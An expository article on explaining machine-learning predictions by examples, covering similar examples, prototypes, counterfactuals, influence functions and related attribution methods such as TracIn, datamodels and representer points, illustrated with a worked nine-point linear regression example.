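# Influence functions and other ways to explain a prediction by examples

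## What does it mean to explain a prediction by pointing to examples?

An explanation by examples accounts for a machine-learning model's output by showing particular cases. These may be past cases similar to the input, training examples that influenced the model, typical members of a class, or an altered version of the input that would have led to a different output. The approach is part of explainable artificial intelligence, the study of how to make the behaviour of complex models understandable to people.

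One way to choose examples is to use an influence function, which estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for more or less. Researchers often show people the highest-scoring examples as an explanation. The technique comes from the robust statistics of the early 1970s. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, credit Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang with making it popular in machine learning in 2017.

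Different methods can produce results that look identical. Three photographs of dogs beside the prediction "dog" could be the nearest images in the training data, the most influential ones or the most typical ones, and a viewer cannot tell which from the photographs alone.

### Training, loss and gradient

Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, define a supervised model as a function that maps the features of an input to a target. For a model that predicts house prices, the features might be size, location and number of rooms, and the target is the price. Developers train such a model on examples that pair an input with its correct output, called the label. Here each training example is a house and the price it sold for.

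Parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A simple pricing model has one weight for each feature, while a large neural network has billions of parameters. The loss measures how far the model's output for an example is from the label. For numerical predictions, a common choice is the square of the difference. Training means adjusting the parameters to make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible.

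The gradient of a loss gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change. Suppose the model prices one small house too high. Slightly lowering the weight on floor area would reduce the loss on that house, and the gradient shows both this and how quickly the loss would fall. Each training example has its own gradient, and reducing the loss on two examples can require opposite changes to the same parameter. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to lower the average loss, and stops near a point where the examples' gradients roughly cancel.

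After training, a typical neural network keeps only its parameters. A network trained on house sales, for example, does not look up those sales when it prices a new house. Methods that link a prediction to particular training examples therefore have to reconstruct the link afterwards, and they differ in how they define it.

### Features of the input, or other cases

The query is the input whose prediction someone wants to explain, together with its output. One broad approach, feature attribution, scores the parts of the query. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, list several versions: importance values for the columns of a table, highlighting for the words of a sentence, and, for images, a saliency map that shows how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. If a model classifies the review "The movie is not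 that bad" as positive, a feature explanation might mark the words "not" and "bad", while an explanation by examples would show other reviews.

Poché and colleagues sort example-based explanations by how the example, the query and the model relate to each other. Most of their survey covers "natural" examples, which are real members of the training data rather than examples that a second model generates.

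Similar examples, also called nearest-neighbour explanations, are the training examples closest to the query under a stated distance or similarity. If the distance compares raw inputs, the explanation describes the data but says little about the model, so newer methods compare the network's internal representations of the inputs, or give more weight to the features that are important to the model's prediction. Even then, the reader may misread the resemblance. In an example from Poché and colleagues, two objects are both red and round, and a person may assume that colour links them when the model relied on shape.

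Influential examples are the training examples with the largest effect on the trained model or on one of its predictions. Training-data attribution methods score training examples by their contribution to a chosen behaviour of a trained model, and influence functions are the best known of these methods. The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to retrain the model without it and record how the query's loss changes. This change, called the leave-one-out effect, soon takes too much compute to measure for every example.

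Prototypes are examples, or parts of examples, that represent a class or a whole data set. Criticisms are the examples that the chosen prototypes represent badly. Most selection methods summarise the data without using the trained model, but some neural networks contain prototypes and classify a new image by comparing its patches with them.

A counterfactual input is a changed version of the query that would receive a different output. Bodria and colleagues' illustration deletes one word from the film review, which leaves "The movie is that bad" and turns the prediction negative. A natural counterfactual is the closest training example to which the model gives a different output. It is realistic because it is real data, but data sets are sparse, so it may differ from the query in many respects at once. A generated counterfactual can differ in only one respect, but with images and other complex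 data it may not resemble anything real. Poché and colleagues also cover semi-factuals, or "even if" cases, which are examples as far from the query as possible that still receive the same output.

The table compares these kinds, with saliency maps added for contrast.

| Kind | What the reader receives | Relation to the prediction | Does the method consult the trained model? | Do training labels matter? | One prediction or the whole model? |
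|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | Training examples closest to the query | Resemblance under the stated distance | Only if the distance uses the model's internal representation or its feature weights | Usually not for the ranking, though people often see them beside the examples | One prediction |
| Influential examples | Training examples with the largest positive or negative scores | Effect of the example, through training, on the model's behaviour | Yes | Yes, through the loss | One prediction; some methods also rank examples for the whole model |
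| Prototypes | Representative examples or parts of examples | Typicality of a class or data set | Often not; some models have prototypes built in | Yes, if the method works class by class | The data set or the whole model; one prediction where the model itself uses prototypes |
| Criticisms | Examples that the prototypes represent badly | Departure from what is typical | Often not | Yes, if the method works class by class | The data set or the whole model |
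| Counterfactual inputs | A changed query, or a nearby real example, with a different output | Contrast: this difference in the input goes with a different output | Yes | No; the model's own outputs decide | One prediction |
| Saliency maps | A score for each part of the query | Dependence of the output on that part | Yes | No | One prediction |

Suppose someone corrects a typing error in the recorded price of one training house without retraining the model. The house's distance from the query stays the same, but its influence score changes, because the score depends on the loss and the loss depends on the label, which here is the price.

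### The tradition of precedent

Explaining by examples predates the current interest in neural networks. It grew out of case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system solves a new problem by finding a similar past one and reusing its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, illustrate the idea with a physician whose patient reminds him of one he treated two weeks earlier. If the reminder came from important symptoms rather than, say, hair colour, he can use the earlier diagnosis and treatment. Aamodt and Plaza trace the field to Roger Schank's work on memory and reminding, and name CYRUS as the first case-based reasoning system. Janet Kolodner built it at Yale to answer questions about the travels and meetings of former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance.

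Law was a natural application of case-based reasoning (CBR). Edwina Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts developed HYPO, a system that used precedents to construct and assess arguments for both sides of a dispute. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, gives the example of a tax lawyer who wants a home-office deduction for a client. The lawyer must find earlier cases in which the deduction was granted and show that they are more relevant than the cases in which it was refused. A list of favourable cases would not be enough, but many explanations by examples consist only of such a list.

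Leake also thought that precedents would make users more likely to accept a system's answers. Rule-based systems had to justify their answers with rules that users might not understand or accept, and he believed at the time that neural networks could not explain their decisions at all. A case-based system could show users the prior cases behind its answer.

Within three years researchers were trying to give neural networks the same advantage. Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, used the trained model to measure the distance between cases and gave the cases it treated as most alike as the explanation. A South Korean group working in parallel estimated how much each feature mattered by setting it to zero and measuring the average change in the network's predictions over the training set, then used these estimates as weights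 in a nearest-neighbour search. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, use the term twin systems for such pairings, in which a case-based system running on the same data explains the network's predictions. They checked 1,102 search results and found only 34 papers on true twins, describing 21 distinct systems.

One illustration shows the appeal of explaining a prediction by examples. A network classifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training images in the network's internal representation are labeled 0 but look like sixes, which makes the mistake understandable.

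In a case-based system, the retrieved case helps produce the answer, whereas in a twin, a separate procedure picks the cases after the network has produced the answer. Keane and Kenny report an older distinction between transparency, which concerns how a system reached its answer, and justification, which concerns why the answer is a good one. Recent sales of comparable houses can justify a price estimate well even if those sales had little effect on the network that produced it.

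### Faithfulness and plausibility

Current research makes a related distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case in this situation.

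Their invented example of a heat-map, which colours the words in a text by supposed importance, has one of the two properties and none of the other. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon find the explanations with real words more convincing, trust the model more in those cases, and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Conversely, a full printout of a network's parameters and arithmetic would reflect its computation exactly but convince almost nobody.

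Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject better user performance as evidence of faithfulness, for the reason the heat-map illustrates. They expect no method to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information, and they ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree rather than as a yes or no.

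Degrees of faithfulness are hard to measure. A common test for feature explanations erases the supposedly important words and checks whether the output changes. The equivalent test for training examples is to remove them and retrain the model. These tests are only proxies, because nobody can observe the model's reasoning process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

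### Two kinds of reader

How much faithfulness matters depends on the reader. A developer looking for faults wants to know what in the data or the model produced a bad output, so they can relabel an example, delete it or collect more data. An explanation that looks odd may be the most useful kind for this reader, because the oddity may be the fault. The developer can also check the explanation by changing the data and retraining the model.

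The other reader is someone deciding whether to rely on an output, such as a doctor, a loan officer, or a rejected loan applicant. Burkart and Huber observe that people whose loans are approved will probably never ask for a detailed explanation, while those who are refused have good reason to. This reader cannot retrain the model and usually has one output to judge. The explanation needs to help them tell a good output from a bad one, and only experiments with people can establish whether it does.

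Poché and colleagues partly match the methods to these uses. They consider similar examples relevant to decisions people make with a model's help, and influential examples useful for cleaning up training data. They also caution that, with any of these methods, people cannot draw conclusions from the examples without knowing the data set thoroughly. Developers often have some of that knowledge, but loan applicants almost never do.

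### A nine-point example

We can compare the methods on a data set small enough to check by hand. It has nine training examples, each with two input features and a numerical label. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the features and w₁ and w₂ are the weights it learns. The loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and the label. Training sets both weights to 1.

| Examples | Input (x₁, x₂) | Label y | Model's prediction | Loss on each example |
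|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four training examples | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Four training examples | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 |
| One training example, D | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The query | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 |

D is an outlier. Weights of 0.5 would fit the other eight examples exactly but give D a prediction of 1, when its label is 4. The fitted weights are a compromise between D and the other examples. For the first weight, each of the four examples at (1, 0) contributes 0.5 to the gradient, so a lower weight would reduce that example's loss. D contributes −2, so a higher weight would reduce its loss. The four examples at (0, 1) contribute nothing because their first feature is zero. The total is 4 × 0.5 − 2 = 0, and the same sum holds for the second weight, so training no longer changes the weights.

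We want to explain the model's prediction for the query, which has the same input and label as four of the training examples. The model still predicts 1, twice the correct value.

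## What does an influence function compute?

An influence function estimates a training example's leave-one-out effect, the change in the query's loss after retraining without that example. Ranking all the training examples by measuring this effect directly would take one extra training run per example.

Retraining once per training example is slow even for small models. The heavily optimised code in *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) trains a small image classifier in 17 seconds on one graphics processor, using half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 labelled training images. At that speed, one training run per image would still take almost ten days. For large language models, this approach is infeasible because a single pretraining run costs millions of dollars, according to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse and colleagues, 2023).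 Influence functions replace the extra runs with a calculation on the existing model.

### Deriving the score

Suppose a model with parameters θ is trained on n examples. Lᵢ(θ) is the loss on example i, and R(θ) is the average loss over the training set. The goal of training is to find the parameters θ̂ that minimize R.

Deleting an example is an abrupt change, so to use calculus we instead give example i an extra weight ε that can vary gradually. Let θ̂(ε) be the parameters that minimise R(θ) + εLᵢ(θ). Each example already has weight 1/n in the average, so setting ε to 1/n adds a second copy of example i, and setting it to −1/n removes the example. The derivation has four steps, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) gives it in full.

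1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇Lᵢ(θ̂(ε)) = 0, where ∇ stands for the gradient.
2. This equation holds for every small ε, so its left side does not change as ε changes. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives H · dθ̂/dε + gᵢ = 0. The first term is the change in the gradient that comes from moving the parameters, and the second is the direct push from the extra weight on example i.
3. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹gᵢ.
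4. By the chain rule, the query's loss changes at the rate g_testᵀ · dθ̂/dε = −g_testᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

With a single parameter, step 3 divides the slope of the example's loss by the curvature of the average loss to get how far the parameter moves. The same slope moves the parameter a long way when the average loss is nearly flat, but hardly at all when it curves sharply, because then even a small move noticeably raises the loss on the other examples. With many parameters, the Hessian H replaces the single curvature and also accounts for how a change in one parameter shifts the best value of another.

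The influence score is the result of step 4 with its sign reversed, g_testᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ. Giving an example more weight lowers the query's loss if the score is positive (the example is helpful) and raises the loss if the score is negative (the example is harmful). Koh and Liang's formula keeps the minus sign, so a helpful example has a negative value in their notation. Removing an example corresponds to setting ε to −1/n, so the query's loss should change by about the score divided by n.

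"Helpful" refers only to the loss being measured, and some researchers do not measure it against the correct label. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the model's predicted label instead. A positive score then means the example made the model more confident in its prediction, even if the prediction was wrong.

### What the derivation assumes

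Training must have reached a true minimum, because otherwise the gradient in step 1 is not zero. H must have an inverse, which means that at that minimum the loss curves upwards in every direction. If some direction is flat, many parameter settings fit equally well, and there is no single new minimum to calculate. The change must also be small, because the score is a slope at ε = 0, and predicting the effect of removing an example means extending that slope in a straight line to ε = −1/n. This distance is usually short for a large data set and long for a small one.

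Neural networks usually violate the first two conditions. Grosse and colleagues explain that large networks have more parameters than the data can determine, and that developers stop training early to save money and avoid overfitting. The loss may then curve downwards in some directions. The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible but changes the quantity being estimated. Several studies have found influence scores inaccurate for deep networks.

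### From outliers to neural networks

Statisticians developed the influence function to study how much a few unusual observations can distort an estimate. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function of the distribution of the data and took its first derivative. Breheny's lecture notes on nonparametric statistics interpret this kind of derivative as the rate at which a statistic changes when a small amount of another distribution contaminates the data. A single extreme observation can pull the mean any distance, but it has a limited effect on a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme observations before averaging.

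*Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) gives a single number for how far the fitted coefficients move when one data point is actually deleted. In linear regression, an exact formula gives the new coefficients from the original fit, so there is no need to run a new regression for every point. Cook applied his measure to data relating employment to six economic variables from 1947 to 1962. The year with the largest effect was 1951, which he noted was the first full year of the Korean War. The model fitted 1956 worst, but that year had much less effect on the coefficients. The points with the largest errors are therefore not necessarily the most influential.

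Koh and Liang applied the method to much larger models. They cite a 1980 example from statistics with 24 observations and 10 parameters. Their own first test used 55,000 images of handwritten digits and a logistic regression, a simple classifier, with 7,840 parameters. For one misclassified digit, they removed the 500 training images with the largest scores one at a time, retraining the model after each removal. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

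Koh and Liang also tested the method, with damping, on a small neural network that had not finished converging. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. This evidence is limited because the network had only 2,616 parameters and because, after each removal, they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again.

### The nine-point example, worked in full

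The nine-point example meets the first two conditions exactly, so any error in the scores comes from the size of the change. For a linear model with halved squared loss, each example contributes the products of its features to H. Averaging over the nine examples gives a 2 × 2 matrix with 5/9 on the diagonal and 1/9 elsewhere. The 1/9 entries come from D, the only example with two non-zero features. The inverse of H has 1.875 on the diagonal and −0.375 off it.

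The query's gradient is (0.5, 0) because its prediction is 0.5 too high and only the first weight affects it. Multiplying this gradient by the inverse Hessian gives H⁻¹g_test = (0.9375, −0.1875). Each training example's influence score is the dot product of this vector with the example's gradient. For D, the score is 0.9375 × (−2) + (−0.1875) × (−2) = −1.5.

| Example removed | Its gradient | Influence score | Predicted change in the query's loss (score ÷ 9) | Actual change after retraining |
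|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four at (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | +0.469 | +0.052 | +0.074 |
| One of the four at (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | −0.094 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| D | (−2, −2) | −1.5 | −0.167 | −0.125 |

The examples at (1, 0) are helpful because they hold the first weight down, closer to the 0.5 that would fit the query. The examples at (0, 1) are slightly harmful, even though the first weight doesn't affect their predictions. They hold down the second weight, which leaves more of D's large label for the first weight to fit. If we remove one of them and retrain, the second weight rises to 1.132, the first falls to 0.974, and the query's prediction improves a little.

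The nine scores add up to zero, apart from rounding (4 × 0.469 − 4 × 0.094 − 1.5 = 0). This always happens at a true minimum without damping, because the training gradients sum to zero there. So unless every score is zero, the full ranking contains both helpful and harmful examples.

All the predicted changes have the right sign, but none is exact. The predicted change for D is impossible because it would take the query's loss from 0.125 to below zero, and a squared loss cannot be negative.

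Part of the error lies in the estimated weights. D contributes to the curvature in H, and the calculation keeps that contribution when it removes D. It therefore predicts that both weights will fall from 1 to 0.667, but retraining lowers them to 0.5. Cook's exact formula corrects this by dividing the estimated shift by 1 − v, where v is the example's leverage, which measures how strongly its label can pull the fit towards itself, given its features. D has a leverage of 1/3, so the estimated shift of 0.333 becomes 0.5. An example at (1, 0) has a leverage of 5/24, so the estimated rise of 0.104 in the first weight becomes 0.132.

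The rest of the error comes from treating the query's loss curve as a straight line. The loss falls steeply at first and flattens out as the prediction approaches 0.5. Following the initial slope over the true shift of 0.5 would give a drop of 0.25, twice the real one. For D, the two errors partly cancel, because the estimated shift is too small and the assumed slope is too steep. For an example at (1, 0), both errors make the estimate too low, so the table has 0.052 where retraining gives 0.074.

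Removing D makes the query's prediction exactly right, so D accounts for the query's whole error in the leave-one-out sense. Removing any other single example changes the prediction by at most 0.132. D has this much effect because its own error is four times as large as any other example's, and because no similar example counterbalances it.

### Approximating the Hessian in large models

H has four entries for a model with two weights, but a billion billion for a model with a billion weights, far too many to store or invert. Practical methods avoid building the full matrix. They also save work by calculating H⁻¹g_test once for each query and then taking its dot product with every training gradient.

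Iterative solvers approximate H⁻¹g_test by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H. Software can multiply H by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without constructing H. One solver, conjugate gradients, goes through the whole training set at every iteration. Koh and Liang found it faster to use LiSSA, which samples one example or a small batch each time. LiSSA uses a matrix version of the series 1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …. If we use the full H at each step in the nine-point example, D's score starts at −1, then moves to −1.33 and −1.44, approaching −1.5.

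Stopping early discards the later terms of the series, which matter most in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and sampling adds noise. But the method doesn't need to assume anything about the structure of H. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. Grosse and colleagues note that accurate results often take thousands of iterations, which must be run again for each new query.

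Kronecker-factored curvature, or K-FAC, moves most of this cost into a single calculation for each model. It discards information in several stages:

- As used for influence functions, it replaces H with the Gauss-Newton approximation, which ignores the curvature of the network's own mapping from parameters to outputs.
- It treats the layers of the network as independent, so it drops every interaction between weights in different layers.
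- Within a layer, it assumes that the layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. This lets it replace one huge matrix with two small ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix would have a trillion entries, and the two small ones have about a million each.

A refinement called EK-FAC remeasures the curvature along each of the main directions that K-FAC finds, but it still misses interactions between those directions. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found it about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster. But they judged accuracy against a modified training problem that keeps the model close to its existing parameters and outputs, not against retraining without the example. They also held the attention layers fixed and calculated influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers,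 which contain most of a transformer's parameters.

Even with fast curvature calculations, every training example still needs a gradient. Computing one for each passage in the pretraining data would take as much computation as pretraining itself. For some queries, Grosse and colleagues therefore scored only the 10,000 passages with the strongest keyword match to the query. They acknowledge that this filter biases the results considerably. It is likely to exclude passages that influenced the model but don't share the query's vocabulary.

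Gradient projection instead shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. The result is a much shorter list of numbers, and dot products between these short lists stay close to the originals. TRAK and LoGra are two such methods. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that can store compressed gradients and reuse them for later queries. Compression loses some differences between examples, since two distinct gradients can have similar short versions.

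The simplest option is to ignore curvature and take the dot product of the two gradients, which is equivalent to replacing H with the identity matrix. The nine-point example is small enough that we can compare the effects of these shortcuts directly.

| Treatment of curvature | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (0, 1) | Score of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact H | +0.469 | −0.094 | −1.5 |
| Damping with λ = 1/3 | +0.286 | −0.036 | −1 |
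| The two weights treated as separate layers | +0.45 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Each gradient compressed to one number, the sum of its entries | +0.188 | +0.188 | −1.5 |
| No curvature (gradient dot product) | +0.25 | 0 | −1 |

Every treatment ranks D as the most harmful example. The scores for the examples at (0, 1) are less reliable, because these examples affect the query only through the interaction between the two weights. Any method that drops the interaction gives them a score of zero. The compression in the fourth row, which is far more drastic than any used in practice, makes them indistinguishable from the examples at (1, 0).

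### Following the loss through training

TracIn is based on what happened during training rather than on the effect of removing an example. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from an idealised run that trains on one example at a time. They credit each step's change in the query's loss to the example used in that step. These credits add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss over training.

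A gradient step of size η on example i moves the parameters by −ηgᵢ, so the query's loss falls by about η(g_test · gᵢ), with both gradients taken at that point in training. TracIn adds up these products over all the steps that used the example. It doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, and it doesn't use an inverse Hessian.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that training on one example at a time, as in the ideal case, would be far too slow. Real training uses batches, so TracIn splits the effect of each batch among its examples according to their gradient products. Replaying every step would also be impractical, so the usual version, TracInCP, adds up the products at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates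 less accurate.

The choice of checkpoints can change TracIn's results. Garima and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, then ranked the images by their influence on their own loss, on the theory that a mislabelled image mostly helps the model fit that same image. An early checkpoint found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one found more of the trucks, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. TracIn found more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the top fifth of its ranking, while influence functions found fewer than half. Both methods used only the network's last layer to limit computation. The test also differs from explaining a query because it measures each example's effect on itself.

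In the nine-point example, D's score changes sign during training. If both weights start at 0, the query's prediction is too low at first and D pushes the weights up, so the dot product of their gradients is +2. At the end of training, the query's prediction is too high and D still pushes the weights up, so the product is −1. Adding the products from these two checkpoints with equal step sizes gives D a score of +1, which makes it look helpful even though removing it would completely correct the query's prediction. The query's loss is 0.125 at both the start and the end, so there is no overall change for TracIn to divide among the examples.

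Garima and colleagues argue that leave-one-out effects can understate an example's importance when the training set contains several near-copies of it. Deleting one copy changes almost nothing, even when the copies together matter a great deal. TracIn assigns each copy credit for the steps in which the model trained on it.

### Learning from many retrained models

Datamodels return to retraining, but use the same set of retrained networks for many queries. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the training images. This would take about a week on a machine with eight graphics processors, which they report can train 40,000 models a day. For each query, they recorded how strongly every network preferred the correct class to its closest rival. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts this margin from which training images the network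 had seen.

The formula has one weight for each training image, which estimates how much the image's presence raises or lowers the margin. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on relatively few images. When the researchers trained new networks on other random halves, the formula's predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average results. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images, chosen by their weights, was enough to make the networks misclassify the test image.

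These results are averaged over many random starting points, so they describe networks trained this way in general rather than explain why one particular network gave an output. They also depend on the size of the subsets. If a subset of the nine-point example contains two of the points at (1, 0), two at (0, 1), and D, both weights are 1.25. Removing D then lowers the query's loss by 0.281 instead of 0.125, because fewer ordinary examples offset D's effect on the weights.

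Data Shapley, another method in this family, adds an example to many possible training subsets and averages the difference it makes, using a fixed weight for each subset. Computing this average exactly takes far more retraining than leave-one-out because it covers every subset the example could join.

### Methods in use in 2026

Recent work on language models relies mainly on gradient products, with or without a correction for curvature. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods on GPT-2-type models, all using compressed gradients. GradSim applies no curvature correction, TrackStar estimates curvature from correlations among the gradients, and the third method is K-FAC. The paper omits the EK-FAC refinement because it did not clearly improve the results, and it scales every gradient to the same length so that a few examples with very large gradients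 don't dominate the rankings.

Other methods, including SOURCE and MAGIC, estimate how an example's effect carries through the later steps of training. Sindlinger and colleagues consider these methods closer in principle to the leave-one-out effect but excluded them from their comparison because they scale poorly to many queries. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares SOURCE with TracIn, TRAK, LoGra, TrackStar, EK-FAC and plain gradient similarity on a fine-tuned model with four billion parameters. Neither comparison includes datamodels, which would require training each language model many times.

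The software now handles much larger models than these. Liu and colleagues report running several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors. Their library also includes a newer method that accounts for AdamW, a widely used training algorithm that adapts the step size for each parameter. TracIn's basic formula leaves out those adjustments because it assumes plain gradient descent.

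## Why are the most influential examples often not the most similar ones?

A nearest-neighbour search and an influence ranking often pick different training examples for the same query. The search ranks examples only by how similar they are to the query. An influence score multiplies a similarity by the weight the example carries in the trained model. This weight is large when the model fits the example badly, so an outlier can rank above an exact match.

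### Two factors in one score

The two factors are easy to separate in a linear model with halved squared loss. There, an example's gradient is its error (the prediction minus the label) multiplied by its input. Putting this into the formula g_testᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ gives:

influence score = query's error × example's error × (x_testᵀ H⁻¹ xᵢ)

The query's error, 0.5 in the nine-point example, is the same for every training example, so it does not affect the ranking. The term in brackets is the similarity between the two inputs, adjusted for curvature and weighted by the training example's error.

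| Examples | Distance from the query | Similarity adjusted for curvature | Example's error | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four at (1, 0) | 0 | 1.875 | 0.5 | +0.469 |
| Four at (0, 1) | 1.41 | −0.375 | 0.5 | −0.094 |
| D at (1, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | −2 | −1.5 |

The examples at (1, 0) have the same input as the query, so they rank first under either measure of similarity. D is a little less similar, but its error is four times as large, so its absolute score is the largest, about three times the next largest.

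A nearest-neighbour explanation of this prediction would show four examples labelled 0.5 beside a prediction of 1. A reader could work out the right answer from them, but not why the model got it wrong, because all four examples lower the prediction. The prediction is too high because of D, which a reader might find an odd choice, since neither its input nor its label of 4 matches the query.

A method that listed only helpful examples would drop D and rank the neighbours first, but it would not remove outliers in general. In a classification task, a badly fitted example with the same label as the query may be the most helpful example for many queries.

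Koh and Liang found the same two factors in a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the training error, they overestimated the influence of many images that the model already fitted well. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every 7 appeared helpful for a test image of a 7 and every 1 appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so the plain dot product of two images cannot be negative. Many of the 7s were actually harmful. One was so unlike the test image that training on it made the model less confident that the test image was a 7.

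### Splitting a prediction into shares

Representer points apply the same idea to the prediction instead of the change in loss. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) treats a network as two parts. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer multiplies the features by its weights to produce an output.

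The method has two requirements. The last layer needs an L2 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of its squared weights to the average loss. Training must also reach a point where the gradient is zero. The derivation is then short:

1. Let fᵢ be the features of training example i, and dᵢ the rate at which its loss changes as the model's output for it rises. A zero gradient means that the average of dᵢfᵢ, plus 2λw, is zero, where w stands for the last layer's weights.
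2. Rearranging gives w = Σ αᵢfᵢ, with αᵢ = −dᵢ / (2λn). The weights are a sum of the training examples' features, each multiplied by its own αᵢ.
3. The output for a query with features f is therefore w · f = Σ αᵢ(fᵢ · f).

Each term in the last sum is one training example's share of the output, and the shares add up exactly to the output. An example has a large share only if its αᵢ is large and its features resemble the query's. Yeh and colleagues call examples with positive shares excitatory and those with negative shares inhibitory.

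The nine-point example has no penalty, so the method does not apply to it directly. With a penalty of λ = 1/12, training shrinks both weights from 1 to 0.8, and the query's prediction becomes 0.8. D's share of the prediction is +1.6. The four examples at (1, 0) match the query exactly, but each is inhibitory, with a share of −0.2. The examples at (0, 1) have no share because they have no feature in common with the query. The total is 1.6 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and it would be negative without D's share.

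These shares don't measure the effect of removing an example. D's share is 1.6, but retraining without D lowers the prediction by only 0.425, from 0.8 to 0.375, because the other examples' shares change too. The shares also depend heavily on the penalty. With λ = 1/300, the prediction is 0.99, close to the original value of 1, but D's share rises to 33.7 and the four neighbours together contribute −32.7.

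Inhibitory examples can point to a real problem in the data. In one case from Yeh and colleagues, a network labelled an antelope as a deer. The examples that most strongly inhibited the correct label were images that contained antelopes with other animals and were labelled as the other animal. This suggested that the training data had made the network less likely to predict "antelope" for small antelopes near larger objects.

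For a network trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues retrain the last layer with a penalty to imitate the original outputs. On a network for CIFAR-10, this took less than a minute, and the retrained layer's outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the originals. The method is fast because it uses only the last layer. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, lists this restriction as a drawback compared with influence functions, which can account for the whole model. For example, the method gives a training image no credit for helping the earlier layers learn to detect antlers.

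### Choosing the weight and the similarity

Influence functions and representer points both multiply a weight by a similarity, but they calculate the two factors differently. In *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) ask which scores have this form. They call any score αᵢK(xᵢ, x) a generalized representer. The weight αᵢ belongs to the training example xᵢ and is the same for every query x. K is a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs as the dot product of their feature vectors.

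Their argument starts from axioms, conditions that they think a reasonable score should meet. Five of them lead to the product form:

- **Self-explanation:** an example with no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other.
- **Symmetric zero:** if one example has no effect on a second, the second has none on the first, provided each affects its own prediction.
- **Symmetric cycle:** for any loop of examples, multiplying the scores in one direction around the loop gives the same result as multiplying them in the other.
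- **Continuity:** a tiny change to the query cannot make a score jump.
- **Irreducibility:** the table of scores between training examples never has a negative determinant, whichever examples it includes.

According to the theorem, a score meets all five axioms exactly when it is a generalized representer with a continuous kernel. The theorem allows any real weights, and inhibitory examples depend on negative ones. But for a table with a single example, the last axiom requires the example's score on itself to be zero or more, which rules out negative weights.

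A sixth axiom, efficiency, requires the scores to add up to the prediction. Representer points satisfy it by construction, but influence functions don't always. In the nine-point example, the prediction is 1, but the influence scores add up to 0, even when they measure the effect on the query's prediction instead of its loss.

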